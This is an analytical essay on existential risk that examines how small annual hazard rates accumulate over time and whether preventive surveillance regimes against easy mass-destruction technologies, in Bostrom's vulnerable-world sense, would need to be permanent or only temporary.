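# Permanent or temporary security regimes and the long-run risk of existential catastrophe

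## Annual risk, long-run survival and two kinds of prevention

One danger that philosophers and economists discuss in their work on existential risk is technology that makes mass destruction easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates it with an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard might keep quiet, but other physicists would eventually make the same discovery. If governments banned nuclear physics, the expelled students and professors would wonder why, and some would work out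 the reason. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but not all of them. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with the wrong materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until society has broken down so far that no one can build another bomb.

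In a world like that, civilisation might survive only by stopping every attempt before it happened. People might have to do this forever, or only until some other change, such as a working defence, made it unnecessary. How long prevention must last affects the chance of survival as well as the cost, because small yearly risks add up. A system of prevention that is nearly certain to hold for two centuries can be nearly certain to fail over a hundred thousand years.

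### How yearly risk adds up

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that such a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year in 2500 means that if humanity reaches 2500 intact, it has about a one in a thousand chance of an existential catastrophe within the year. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time.

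The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the standard formula for the chance of surviving to time *t*:

$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s\,ds}$$

Here δ is the hazard rate, and the integral is the area under its curve up to time *t*. To survive a thousand years at a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has to survive every one of those years, so its chance of survival is 0.999 to the power of 1,000. This product becomes the exponential in the formula as the steps shrink from years to instants.

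Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. When it is small, though, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, so a total of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance. A total of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, and a total of 10 leaves about 0.005%. If the total grows without limit, the chance of survival approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

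The table applies the formula to four hazard curves. The first two stay flat. The other two start at 0.1% a year and fall, one in proportion to 1/*t* and the other by half every century.

| Hazard rate | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| One in a million a year, constant | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | 0 |
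| 0.1% a year, falling as 1/*t* | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.1% a year, halving every century | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

An annual risk of 0.1% leaves a 90% chance of survival over one century, but only a one in twenty thousand chance over 10,000 years, about the time since farming began. A government that kept the risk that low for a century might fairly call its policy a success, even though the same annual risk would make long-run survival very unlikely.

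Cutting the annual risk to one in a million greatly improves humanity's odds of surviving the next ten millennia. It also brings the risk close to the natural background. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the annual extinction risk from natural catastrophes below one in 870,000. But if the risk stays at one in a million, the probability of survival falls to 37% after a million years and 0.005% after ten million. Under any constant annual risk above zero, it eventually approaches zero.

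The last row is different because its total hazard is finite. The hazard halves smoothly every century, so it adds up to about 0.144 over all time, which gives an 87% chance of lasting forever. (If the rate instead stayed level within each century and halved at the end of it, the total would be 0.2 and the chance 82%.) In *Survival Strategies*, David Eubanks (2008) expresses such totals as "years at risk", the number of years at the starting rate that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. Here that number is about 144. Nearly all the danger falls in the first few centuries.

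The chance of lasting forever depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the same 0.1% annual risk halved every thousand years instead of every hundred, that chance would be 24%. If it halved every ten thousand years, the chance would be less than one in a million.

A hazard rate can fall towards zero and still leave no chance of surviving forever, as the third row shows. Its rate halves after one century and drops to a tenth of its starting value after nine. But once the early centuries are over, each doubling of the elapsed time adds about 0.07 to the cumulative hazard, so the total grows without limit. Ord (2023) notes in *The Lindy Effect* that, among hazard rates that fall as a power of time, only those that fall faster than 1/*t* leave any chance of lasting forever.

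Even when the chance of survival tends to zero, it can fall very slowly. In the third row, it halves only when the elapsed time grows about a thousandfold, and it is still 10% after a trillion years. A civilisation in this position could outlive most of the stars now shining. Over any period that people could plan for, the size of the early risk matters more than the exact shape of the tail.

A floor under the hazard rate is more serious. Suppose the rate halves every century until it reaches one in a million a year, which takes about a thousand years, and then stays there. The chance of surviving forever is then zero, and the chance of surviving the next million years falls back to about a third. Eubanks makes a similar point about backup copies. Adding one independent copy a year gives data a real chance of lasting forever, but that chance falls back to zero if a single event could destroy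 every copy at once and the yearly probability of that event stays constant.

All these figures assume a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the true rate. Ord considers a rate that is constant but uncertain, with every value from zero up to some maximum equally likely. If the maximum is 0.2% a year, the average is 0.1%, and Ord's formula gives a 5% chance of surviving 10,000 years. That is about a thousand times the chance for a known rate of 0.1%, because the average includes some very safe possible worlds, which make up a growing share of the worlds that survive. Each year of survival is also evidence that the true rate was low all along, although Ord stresses that this improves only the observer's estimate and does not make the object that survived any sturdier. The averaged chance of survival still falls towards zero over time, but putting a single best guess into the formula makes long-run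 survival look less likely than the evidence warrants.

### What makes a world vulnerable

The formula works with a hazard rate from any source. Bostrom gives a reason to think the rate might one day jump. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

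Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present state of the world, which he describes by three features. States cannot reliably detect and stop small groups who break the law in secret. No global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that, among billions, a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual".

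Easy nukes are an example of what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which an easy-destruction technology puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. How easy the technology has to be depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If the same five people, in the same year, could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to be gone within a few years. With city-sized bombs no single attacker can finish the job, but hundreds of attackers acting separately could, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. (He also describes vulnerabilities that arise from accidents, or from incentives that would tempt ordinary governments and consumers.)

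Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's threshold is also lower than existential catastrophe. His hypothesis defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Bostrom estimates that 15% is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He chose the lower bar because he thinks that disasters well short of extinction could already justify drastic measures. But humanity could recover from one such disaster, or even several. The hazard rate in the survival formula counts only catastrophes from which humanity cannot recover, so an argument that devastation is nearly certain does not by itself show that extinction is nearly certain.

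The two are still connected. In the pessimistic version of easy nukes, the wars stop when nobody can assemble a bomb any more, but survivors pass on the knowledge, and the danger returns as soon as someone relearns how to make sheet glass and electric generators. A civilisation caught in that cycle might survive indefinitely without making lasting progress. If the cycle had no way out, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

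### Permanent and transitional regimes

Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy method of doing unacceptable damage. It closes when technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent that damage, or when civilisation loses the ability to use the method. Even that loss might not be enough, since finished bombs could outlast the factories that made them. If no protective technology is possible and civilisation keeps the ability to use the method, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks there may be no possible protection against nuclear weapons. He also allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the control over nature that it could ever have.

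He calls a world "stabilised" if the vulnerability is still open but changes in policing or governance keep it from ending in disaster. For easy-destruction technology, he argues that this would take preventive policing, the capacity to detect and stop almost any forbidden destructive act before someone carries it out. A stabilised world still contains the dangerous capability, so the danger returns if the policing stops.

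A permanent regime is preventive governance that must stay in force for as long as civilisation keeps the dangerous capability, while a transitional regime is needed only until some other change makes the capability harmless. The two might look identical at first, with the same laws and cameras. The people who set up a regime may not know which kind it is, because that depends on whether the capability will ever become harmless.

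The survival formula gives very different results for transitional and permanent regimes. Under a very good regime, the yearly chance of a fatal attempt getting through might be one in ten thousand. If that regime has to last 200 years, after which the danger disappears, cumulative risk is 0.02 and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving. If it has to last 10,000 years, the chance falls to 37%, and over 100,000 years to about 0.005%. A transitional regime can therefore have a constant failure rate, provided that the rate is low and the wait is short, but a permanent regime has to keep improving or start out extremely reliable.

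### State risk and transition risk

State risk and transition risk are a similar pair of terms that could cause confusion here. State risk is the danger from being at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, is the danger from moving to a new level. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, the distinction appears to come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because without a means of deflection, the total chance of a collision grows with every year of waiting. The total danger of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. In 1942, for example, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, the danger would have come from the first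 detonation, whether it happened in 1945 or 1965. Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger has continued since that first detonation.

The word "transitional" refers to how long a regime's prevention lasts, whereas "transition risk" refers to where a danger comes from. Easy-destruction technology is mainly a state risk, because each year in which people know the method is another year in which someone may use it. A transitional regime will therefore usually guard against a state risk. But if the regime can end only when researchers have invented a defence, their research may carry some transition risk of its own.

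State risk and step risk both add to cumulative risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models AI development. Its reference scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, half of which is state risk. Removing all the state risk would double the chance of survival, from 25% to 50%. In the model, slower research adds state risk because the world spends more months at each dangerous level, but it doesn't change the step risk per unit of progress.

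Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is always above zero. If that world stops developing, its hazard rate stays constant and it cannot survive in the long run, even if it could have survived by continuing to develop. They add that returning the world to 1924 would probably lower the hazard rate for a time, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster. Their argument does not rule out a permanent regime, but it implies that a regime which merely freezes technology and leaves some fixed danger in place cannot secure long-run survival.

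### The time of perils and existential security

The hopeful alternative to a constant annual risk is one that rises and then falls. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Only some of these civilisations survive what he called the time of perils. He estimated that humanity's critical period would last a few centuries, and pointed out that the technology that lets a species destroy itself also lets it travel to other worlds. Later writers use "time of perils" for a limited period of high existential risk, followed by lasting low risk if humanity survives it.

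Trammell and Aschenbrenner think anyone who believes today's hazard rate is high has to hope for something of this kind, since a long future is otherwise extremely unlikely. That hope is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose models of the value of reducing risk depend on this assumption, complains that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge his complaint.

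Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* uses the term existential security for what comes after the hump, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The total risk over time must be low, as well as the yearly rate. Ord observes that at a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, only a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90%. He does not think continually lowering the risk requires ever greater effort, because some work, such as building institutions that take new risks seriously, lowers the risk for many later centuries.

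The rule that risk must keep falling has one exception. The universe may limit how long any civilisation can last, for instance because the last stars will die. If that limit is a trillion years away, a constant hazard rate of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only 0.01 over the whole period, which gives humanity a 99% chance of reaching the limit. An extremely low constant rate can therefore be enough, but it has to be about a hundred million times lower than the one-in-a-million rate in the table.

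This leaves open whether the policing ever stops. Sagan's survivors "place limits on what may and what must not be done", but he did not say whether they later lift them. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces the view of the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. Some of the developments he cites would remove a vulnerability permanently, such as cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation that make civilisation immune to biological attack. He also suggests that AI police systems could go on enforcing the same treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, in which case the security regime would be permanent even though the time of perils had ended.

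## The case that prevention must last as long as the danger

The argument for a permanent regime has five steps.

1. Once people have discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, nobody can erase the discovery for good.
2. A few people would use it whatever the punishment.
3. A population of billions will always include some of these people.
4. The only reliable protection is therefore to intercept every attempt before it succeeds.
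5. Interception has to continue for as long as people are able to make the weapon.

Bostrom argues for everything on this list except the last line, which depends on a premise that he leaves open.

Bostrom expects willing attackers because, however reckless or self-defeating an act may be, a person chosen at random has some small chance of wanting to do it. The motive might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, a delusion or plain curiosity. Across billions of people, these small chances add up to a sizeable number of attackers. He adds that a first attack would spread the idea everywhere, making further attacks more likely. Threats do not deter people who accept their own destruction, and arresting them after an attack is too late to prevent the harm.

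Bostrom therefore thinks safety would depend on preventive policing and, for some dangers, on strong global governance as well. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that refused to police its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if its government otherwise works well.

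### How many attempts could get through

An invented example shows roughly how good the policing would have to be. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people would destroy civilisation if they could, and 1% of these 8,000 people try each year. That makes 80 attempts a year. Suppose also that every attempt the police miss succeeds, and that one success is an existential catastrophe. Some of Bostrom's critics think far fewer people would ever try.

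To keep the hazard rate at one in a million a year, the police could miss only about one attempt in 80 million. The table compares this standard with less effective policing.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected misses | Median time to first miss | Chance of no miss in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8 a year | 10 months | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 125 years | 87 years | 0.03% |
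| 99.9999% | 1 in 12,500 years | 8,700 years | 92% |
| All but 1 in 80 million | 1 in a million years | 690,000 years | 99.9% |

Stopping 99.99% of attempts would be extraordinary for any police force, but in this example it would still leave a 50% chance of catastrophe within a lifetime. Even a century without a miss would not show that the police had met the standard in the last row. They would have stopped 8,000 attempts, but the usual statistical test would rule out only miss rates above about one in 2,700. A miss rate that high would mean a 3% risk of catastrophe every year.

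Prevention can fail much more often if each successful attack does less damage. If each bomb could destroy one city, police who stopped 99% of the 80 attempts each year would lose about four cities every five years. That would be dreadful, but it might not end civilisation.

The table also treats the attempts as independent, so that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Real misses would probably cluster, because the same fault in the system would let several attackers through. For a given average miss rate, clustering lowers the hazard a little, since several misses in one year can destroy civilisation only once. But it also means that a high success rate in normal times is not enough. If the whole system failed for one week, then at 80 attempts a year there would be a 79% chance of at least one attempt in that week. A single such week every 10,000 years would push the hazard rate to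 nearly 80 times the target, even if the police stopped every attempt the rest of the time. Attackers might also raise the miss rate by learning from each other's failures or by striking together to overwhelm the police.

### Sotos's model of biotechnology

The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did a similar calculation without the police. He wanted to know how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it, partly because short lifetimes would explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. His model has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups with the means to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. They act independently, and the first use is always fatal. The probability that the civilisation is still there after *y* years is

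$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

For small P, EP is the hazard rate. The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean lifetime is always less than 1/(EP). With the 80 attempts a year in the example above and nobody to stop them, the median would be about three days.

To estimate roughly how large E might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found 585,004 publications with about 1.6 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more. He reasons that a few new inventions could soon give 10,000 people the power to end civilisation. If each had a one in ten million chance of using it per year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years, but the risk would reach 1% after ten years. He thinks policymakers should plan around the shorter time because new drugs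 and vaccines take so long to develop.

Sotos also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who write custom viruses to treat cancer patients. If such viruses could spread easily from person to person, and every employee could turn them into weapons, each employee's yearly chance of misusing them would have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk down to 1%. He suspects that human nature makes this impossible. If access keeps spreading, so that E grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

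The formula is sound, but its inputs are mostly guesses. Sotos has no measurement of P. Publishing on genetic techniques is also a long way from being able to build and spread a weapon, and he accepts that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He presents his medians as a best case for any given average P, because variation between people lowers the chance of survival. This is correct if the average is known, but uncertainty about the average raises the chance of survival, as in Ord's calculation with an unknown hazard rate.

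The assumption that the first use is fatal also matters a great deal. Sotos cites an earlier model by Cooper, in which each attack kills about half the population. The model starts with 10 billion people and assumes that the population grows 2% a year and that each person has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a pathogen. The average time to extinction is 8,000 years. But these figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so the population would crash almost at once. For most of the 8,000 years there would presumably be well under a million people alive, few enough that attackers would be rare. People might therefore survive for millennia, but without anything resembling modern civilisation.

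Sotos's model supports the case for policing mainly by showing that modest improvements do little when E, the number of people with access to the technology, is large. If access grows a thousandfold, the average person must become a thousand times less likely to use the technology for the risk to stay the same. Sotos says nobody knows whether any measure short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P, the probability that a given person uses it, to zero.

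### Why Bostrom thinks milder measures fall short

The most direct alternative is to stop inventing things. Bostrom thinks a general halt would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere, and that the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that Bostrom gives up on this approach too quickly, since researchers could map possible technologies in advance and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. Such a map might keep some weapons from appearing, but it would help little with weapons people already know how to make.

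Another option is to reduce the number of people who want to attack, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". If one person using a weapon could cause a catastrophe, this works only if the number falls to zero, and Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could achieve that. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the expected risk from easy-destruction technology by only 5% or 10%.

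That figure is low because Bostrom is uncertain about future weapons. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. It might take one, a hundred or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new size of the residual and the old one, a gap of about 0.3 powers of ten. If the plausible range covers three powers of ten, the chance that the number falls in that gap is 10%, and if it covers six, the chance is 5%. Halving P in Sotos's model doubles the median survival time, but this is consistent with Bostrom's figure, because doubling the median from three days to six would hardly change the chance of devastation.

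The same reasoning implies that an enormous reduction would help. Cutting the residual to a thousandth of its size would span three powers of ten and might remove half the risk or more, but Bostrom sees no realistic way to do it. He thinks screening could be useful in the first few years of a new technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, by allowing time for something more lasting.

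Secrecy might also delay the danger, though in the easy-nukes story other physicists would eventually make the same discovery. Szilard would struggle to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, because few would listen unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a real example of how a secret can spread. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told a writer that a crude nuclear bomb would be alarmingly simple to build, and mentioned a few of the ingredients. A physicist who read the published interview then worked out a design. The world was still protected because plutonium is difficult to make and governments control it.

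Controls on materials work well in a case like that, but they fail if the ingredients are already widely available, as glass, metal and batteries are in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

The remaining alternative is to develop protective technology first. Bostrom supports speeding up defences and slowing down dangerous inventions to keep the gap between a weapon and its countermeasure as short as possible. But he points out that this cannot solve the problem alone if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction keeps its advantage over defence even at technological maturity. In the second case, there would be no defence left to discover, so waiting longer would achieve nothing.

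Sotos adds that civilisation could be exposed for a very long time even if every weapon can eventually be countered. Suppose, to use his illustrative numbers, that biology allows a million different kinds of attack and each takes a year to counter. If they appear one after another, civilisation is in danger for a million years, although no single danger lasts longer than a year. The argument is weaker if attacks have a lot in common, because a broad defence could then work against many pathogens at once and shorten the period of danger.

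### Whether humanity could grow out of the danger

Sagan thought the trouble was that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and says that wisdom has "grown only falteringly, if at all". In a passage reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he hopes that humanity will become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". Such a society might be able to do without the policing.

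In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what becoming wise would involve, why anyone should expect it to happen, or how it would reduce the risk so much. He grants that prejudice may recede and that people may learn to think more clearly about distant risks. But he considers these trends moderate and familiar, and far too weak to reduce existential risk by the several orders of magnitude that the time of perils hypothesis requires.

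Ord answers that humanity as a whole can acquire virtues that its individual members lack. Thorstad tests this with two of them, unity and patience. A single country that pays for existential safety protects the whole world but counts only the benefit to its own people. If that country has 5% of the world's population, a united humanity would count the benefit to twenty times as many people. Thorstad therefore argues that political unity could make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times more important to those in charge, a large increase but still orders of magnitude less than he thinks Ord needs.

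The bound of twenty is approximate. The factor would be about six for China and India, which each have more than a sixth of the world's people, and about twenty-five for the United States, which has about 4%. More importantly, the bound applies to how much more a united world would *care* about the risk, and the risk itself might fall by more or less than that. If a fatal pathogen can spread from one unpoliced country, bringing that country into the system could cut the risk enormously, even if no government's motivation increased twentyfold. So Thorstad's argument works well against the idea that unity would supply the motive for safety, but less well against Bostrom's idea that global governance would close gaps in enforcement.

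Thorstad doubts that reforms such as citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, which have helped somewhat with climate policy, could persuade a mostly impatient population to make great sacrifices for the far future. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

Even if Thorstad is too pessimistic, greater wisdom would not necessarily end the need for policing. The danger comes from the few people at the extreme, and a humanity that is wiser on average could still include them. Humanity might instead show its collective wisdom by running the regime well. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, suggests that today's semi-anarchic world may lack the collective agency needed for virtues that reduce risk. He also warns that a unified world order could reduce risk well but be "profoundly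 unvirtuous" in other ways. A regime could therefore prevent catastrophe without humanity having become any wiser.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

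People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of global GDP if the yearly cost fell to about $140 per person, or about $1.1 trillion for 8 billion people. The $140 figure is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost to build. He thinks the system might even save money at that price, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

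It is harder to say whether such surveillance would prevent mass destruction. Bostrom says this depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether officers can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could probably handle a considerable part of the range of easy-destruction technologies. That is a much weaker claim than saying it could stop all but one attempt in 80 million. False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have to check about 8,000 innocent people daily. In the example with 80 attempts a year, they would meet a real attacker only every four or five days.

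Without such a system, governments might resort to cruder methods. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few major cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, locking up all 8,000 willing attackers in the example would also put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

### Capacity on standby

Bostrom thinks it would probably be too late to start building a surveillance system once a specific danger appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. The warning time could be days or even hours, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

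International agreement could take even longer. Bostrom's example is the Cold War, when both sides recognised the danger of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. By his estimate, countries spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. He accepts that a more frightening technology might motivate governments more strongly, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat.

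He therefore suggests that states could build the capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance and leave it mostly unused. This would reduce intrusion in ordinary times, but the state would still have the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he proposes designing the system to work only if several independent parties give permission. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one that a government might otherwise rush through in a crisis.

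Nielsen regards Bostrom's proposal as an extreme solution, best considered when the vulnerable world hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He suspects there are other solutions, and suggests research into surveillance with strong guarantees that it protects liberty as well as preventing catastrophe. The two disagree mainly about warning time. Societies can wait, as Nielsen advises, if dangerous technologies usually give years of notice, but with only a week's notice his condition would be met too late to build anything.

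Standby also makes it less obvious what a permanent regime would look like. The sensors, trained staff and legal powers might have to exist forever, while constant surveillance would run only while a danger lasted. But this works only for dangers that pass. If a weapon remained easy to make and there was no defence against it, someone could use it whenever the system was off.

### The premise that makes the regime permanent

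Bostrom claims to have found a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that other considerations might outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He also mentions serious dangers of such measures, including despotism, and offers no overall verdict on whether the world should build the Panopticon. One critic, in a discussion of the post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, conceded that he had been "a little sloppy" in portraying Bostrom's plan as a cure-all, but still thought that even the narrower claim was wrong.

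The capacity Bostrom has in mind is also limited. States would have to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes and prevent international conflicts that could devastate civilisation. His argument supports surveillance for other purposes only where it helps to build that capacity.

He also does not claim that the regime must last forever, since his definitions allow a vulnerability to close. A permanent regime follows from his argument only if at least one easy-destruction technology will never have an adequate defence, some people will always be willing to use it, and a single attack, or several separate ones, could still reach all of humanity. Sotos treats settlements on different planets as separate civilisations because of this last condition, although he expects dangerous biotechnology to arrive before anyone settles the stars.

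Policing would have to continue for as long as new dangers kept appearing, even if every old danger eventually had a defence. But new dangers would stop appearing if technology ever reached maturity, because nothing important would be left to invent. From then on, a regime would be necessary only if some weapon still had no defence. Bostrom's example is nuclear weapons. Sotos suggests an attack on the way living things adjust the activity of their genes to their surroundings. Every known organism has this ability, and no defence could remove the vulnerability without destroying the ability itself. Both examples are conjectures about the limits of technology, offered without proof.

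## The case that few would attack and standing surveillance is unnecessary

Sceptics argue that hardly anyone wants mass destruction and that incompetence or ordinary police work usually stops the few who do. They also expect universal surveillance to fail, or to create enemies and dangers of its own. They mostly leave aside whether there will be a weapon that can never be defended against. The evidence for their claims varies a good deal, and showing that one is true would not settle whether the others are. A person could agree that would-be mass killers are rare and incompetent and still want surveillance, if one successful attack were enough to end civilisation.

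### Whether small groups are becoming deadlier

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, which many people in the technology industry were warning about when Bostrom's paper appeared. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg's index of the theoretical lethality of weapons climbs faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

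This is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't depend on such a trend. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the damage small groups could do would stay about the same until someone discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons. The lack of an upward trend is therefore decent evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one.

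### How many people want mass destruction

Bostrom's guess of more than one willing attacker per million people would mean over 8,000 worldwide, but nobody has counted them. The nearest thing to a count comes from University of Maryland databases of people and groups outside government who have sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that one of these databases lists 541 individuals who used or tried to use such weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of the 541, 178 had criminal motives. Only 184 of the 541 acted alone, and researchers could tie just 27 of them to an ideology.

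Very few of the 541 can have wanted anything like the end of civilisation. The causes in the Maryland data include separatism, opposition to abortion and animal rights. Some of Bostrom's critics think this matters a great deal, because a group that kills for a political goal may accept a compromise and has reason to avoid a weapon that would also kill its own supporters. People who want destruction for its own sake won't bargain, but there are fewer of them, so the critics expect them to be less well connected and less capable.

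These counts cover only people who tried to attack when doing so was hard. They miss anyone who would destroy a city if it took an afternoon but would never spend years learning how. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one as two groups with little or no overlap, and warns that AI could give the second group the skills of the first.

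Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* finds some reassurance in the fact that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But we would expect roughly the same record if Bostrom's figure of one willing attacker per million people were right. Over a 40-year career, 10,000 doctorates a year add up to about 400,000 experts, so the expected number of willing experts in the whole country would be 0.4. We therefore can't tell from decades of peace among biologists whether the world has 8,000 willing attackers or none. In an interview quoted in Thorstad's (2023) *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Ord says that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people with access, which might include someone with omnicidal motives, grows thousands or millions of times larger.

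The number of people willing to attack could also change. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible future in which more people want to destroy humanity, whether to punish past atrocities, end suffering or let AI replace people. It cites the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as a precedent, but that movement asks people to stop having children, so it is weak evidence of violent intent. War is a more ordinary reason to expect change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great-power rivalries would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It expresses more confidence in a higher success rate than in more frequent attempts.

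### Competence and ordinary policing

The sceptics' best evidence comes from a companion database of 593 plots, attacks and other events from 1990 to 2024, most of them ideological. According to Binder, only 284 got as far as an attack or attempted attack. Those 284 killed 546 people that the researchers know of, about 16 a year, though the true figure is probably higher. By comparison, Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning in September 2001 with hijacked airliners.

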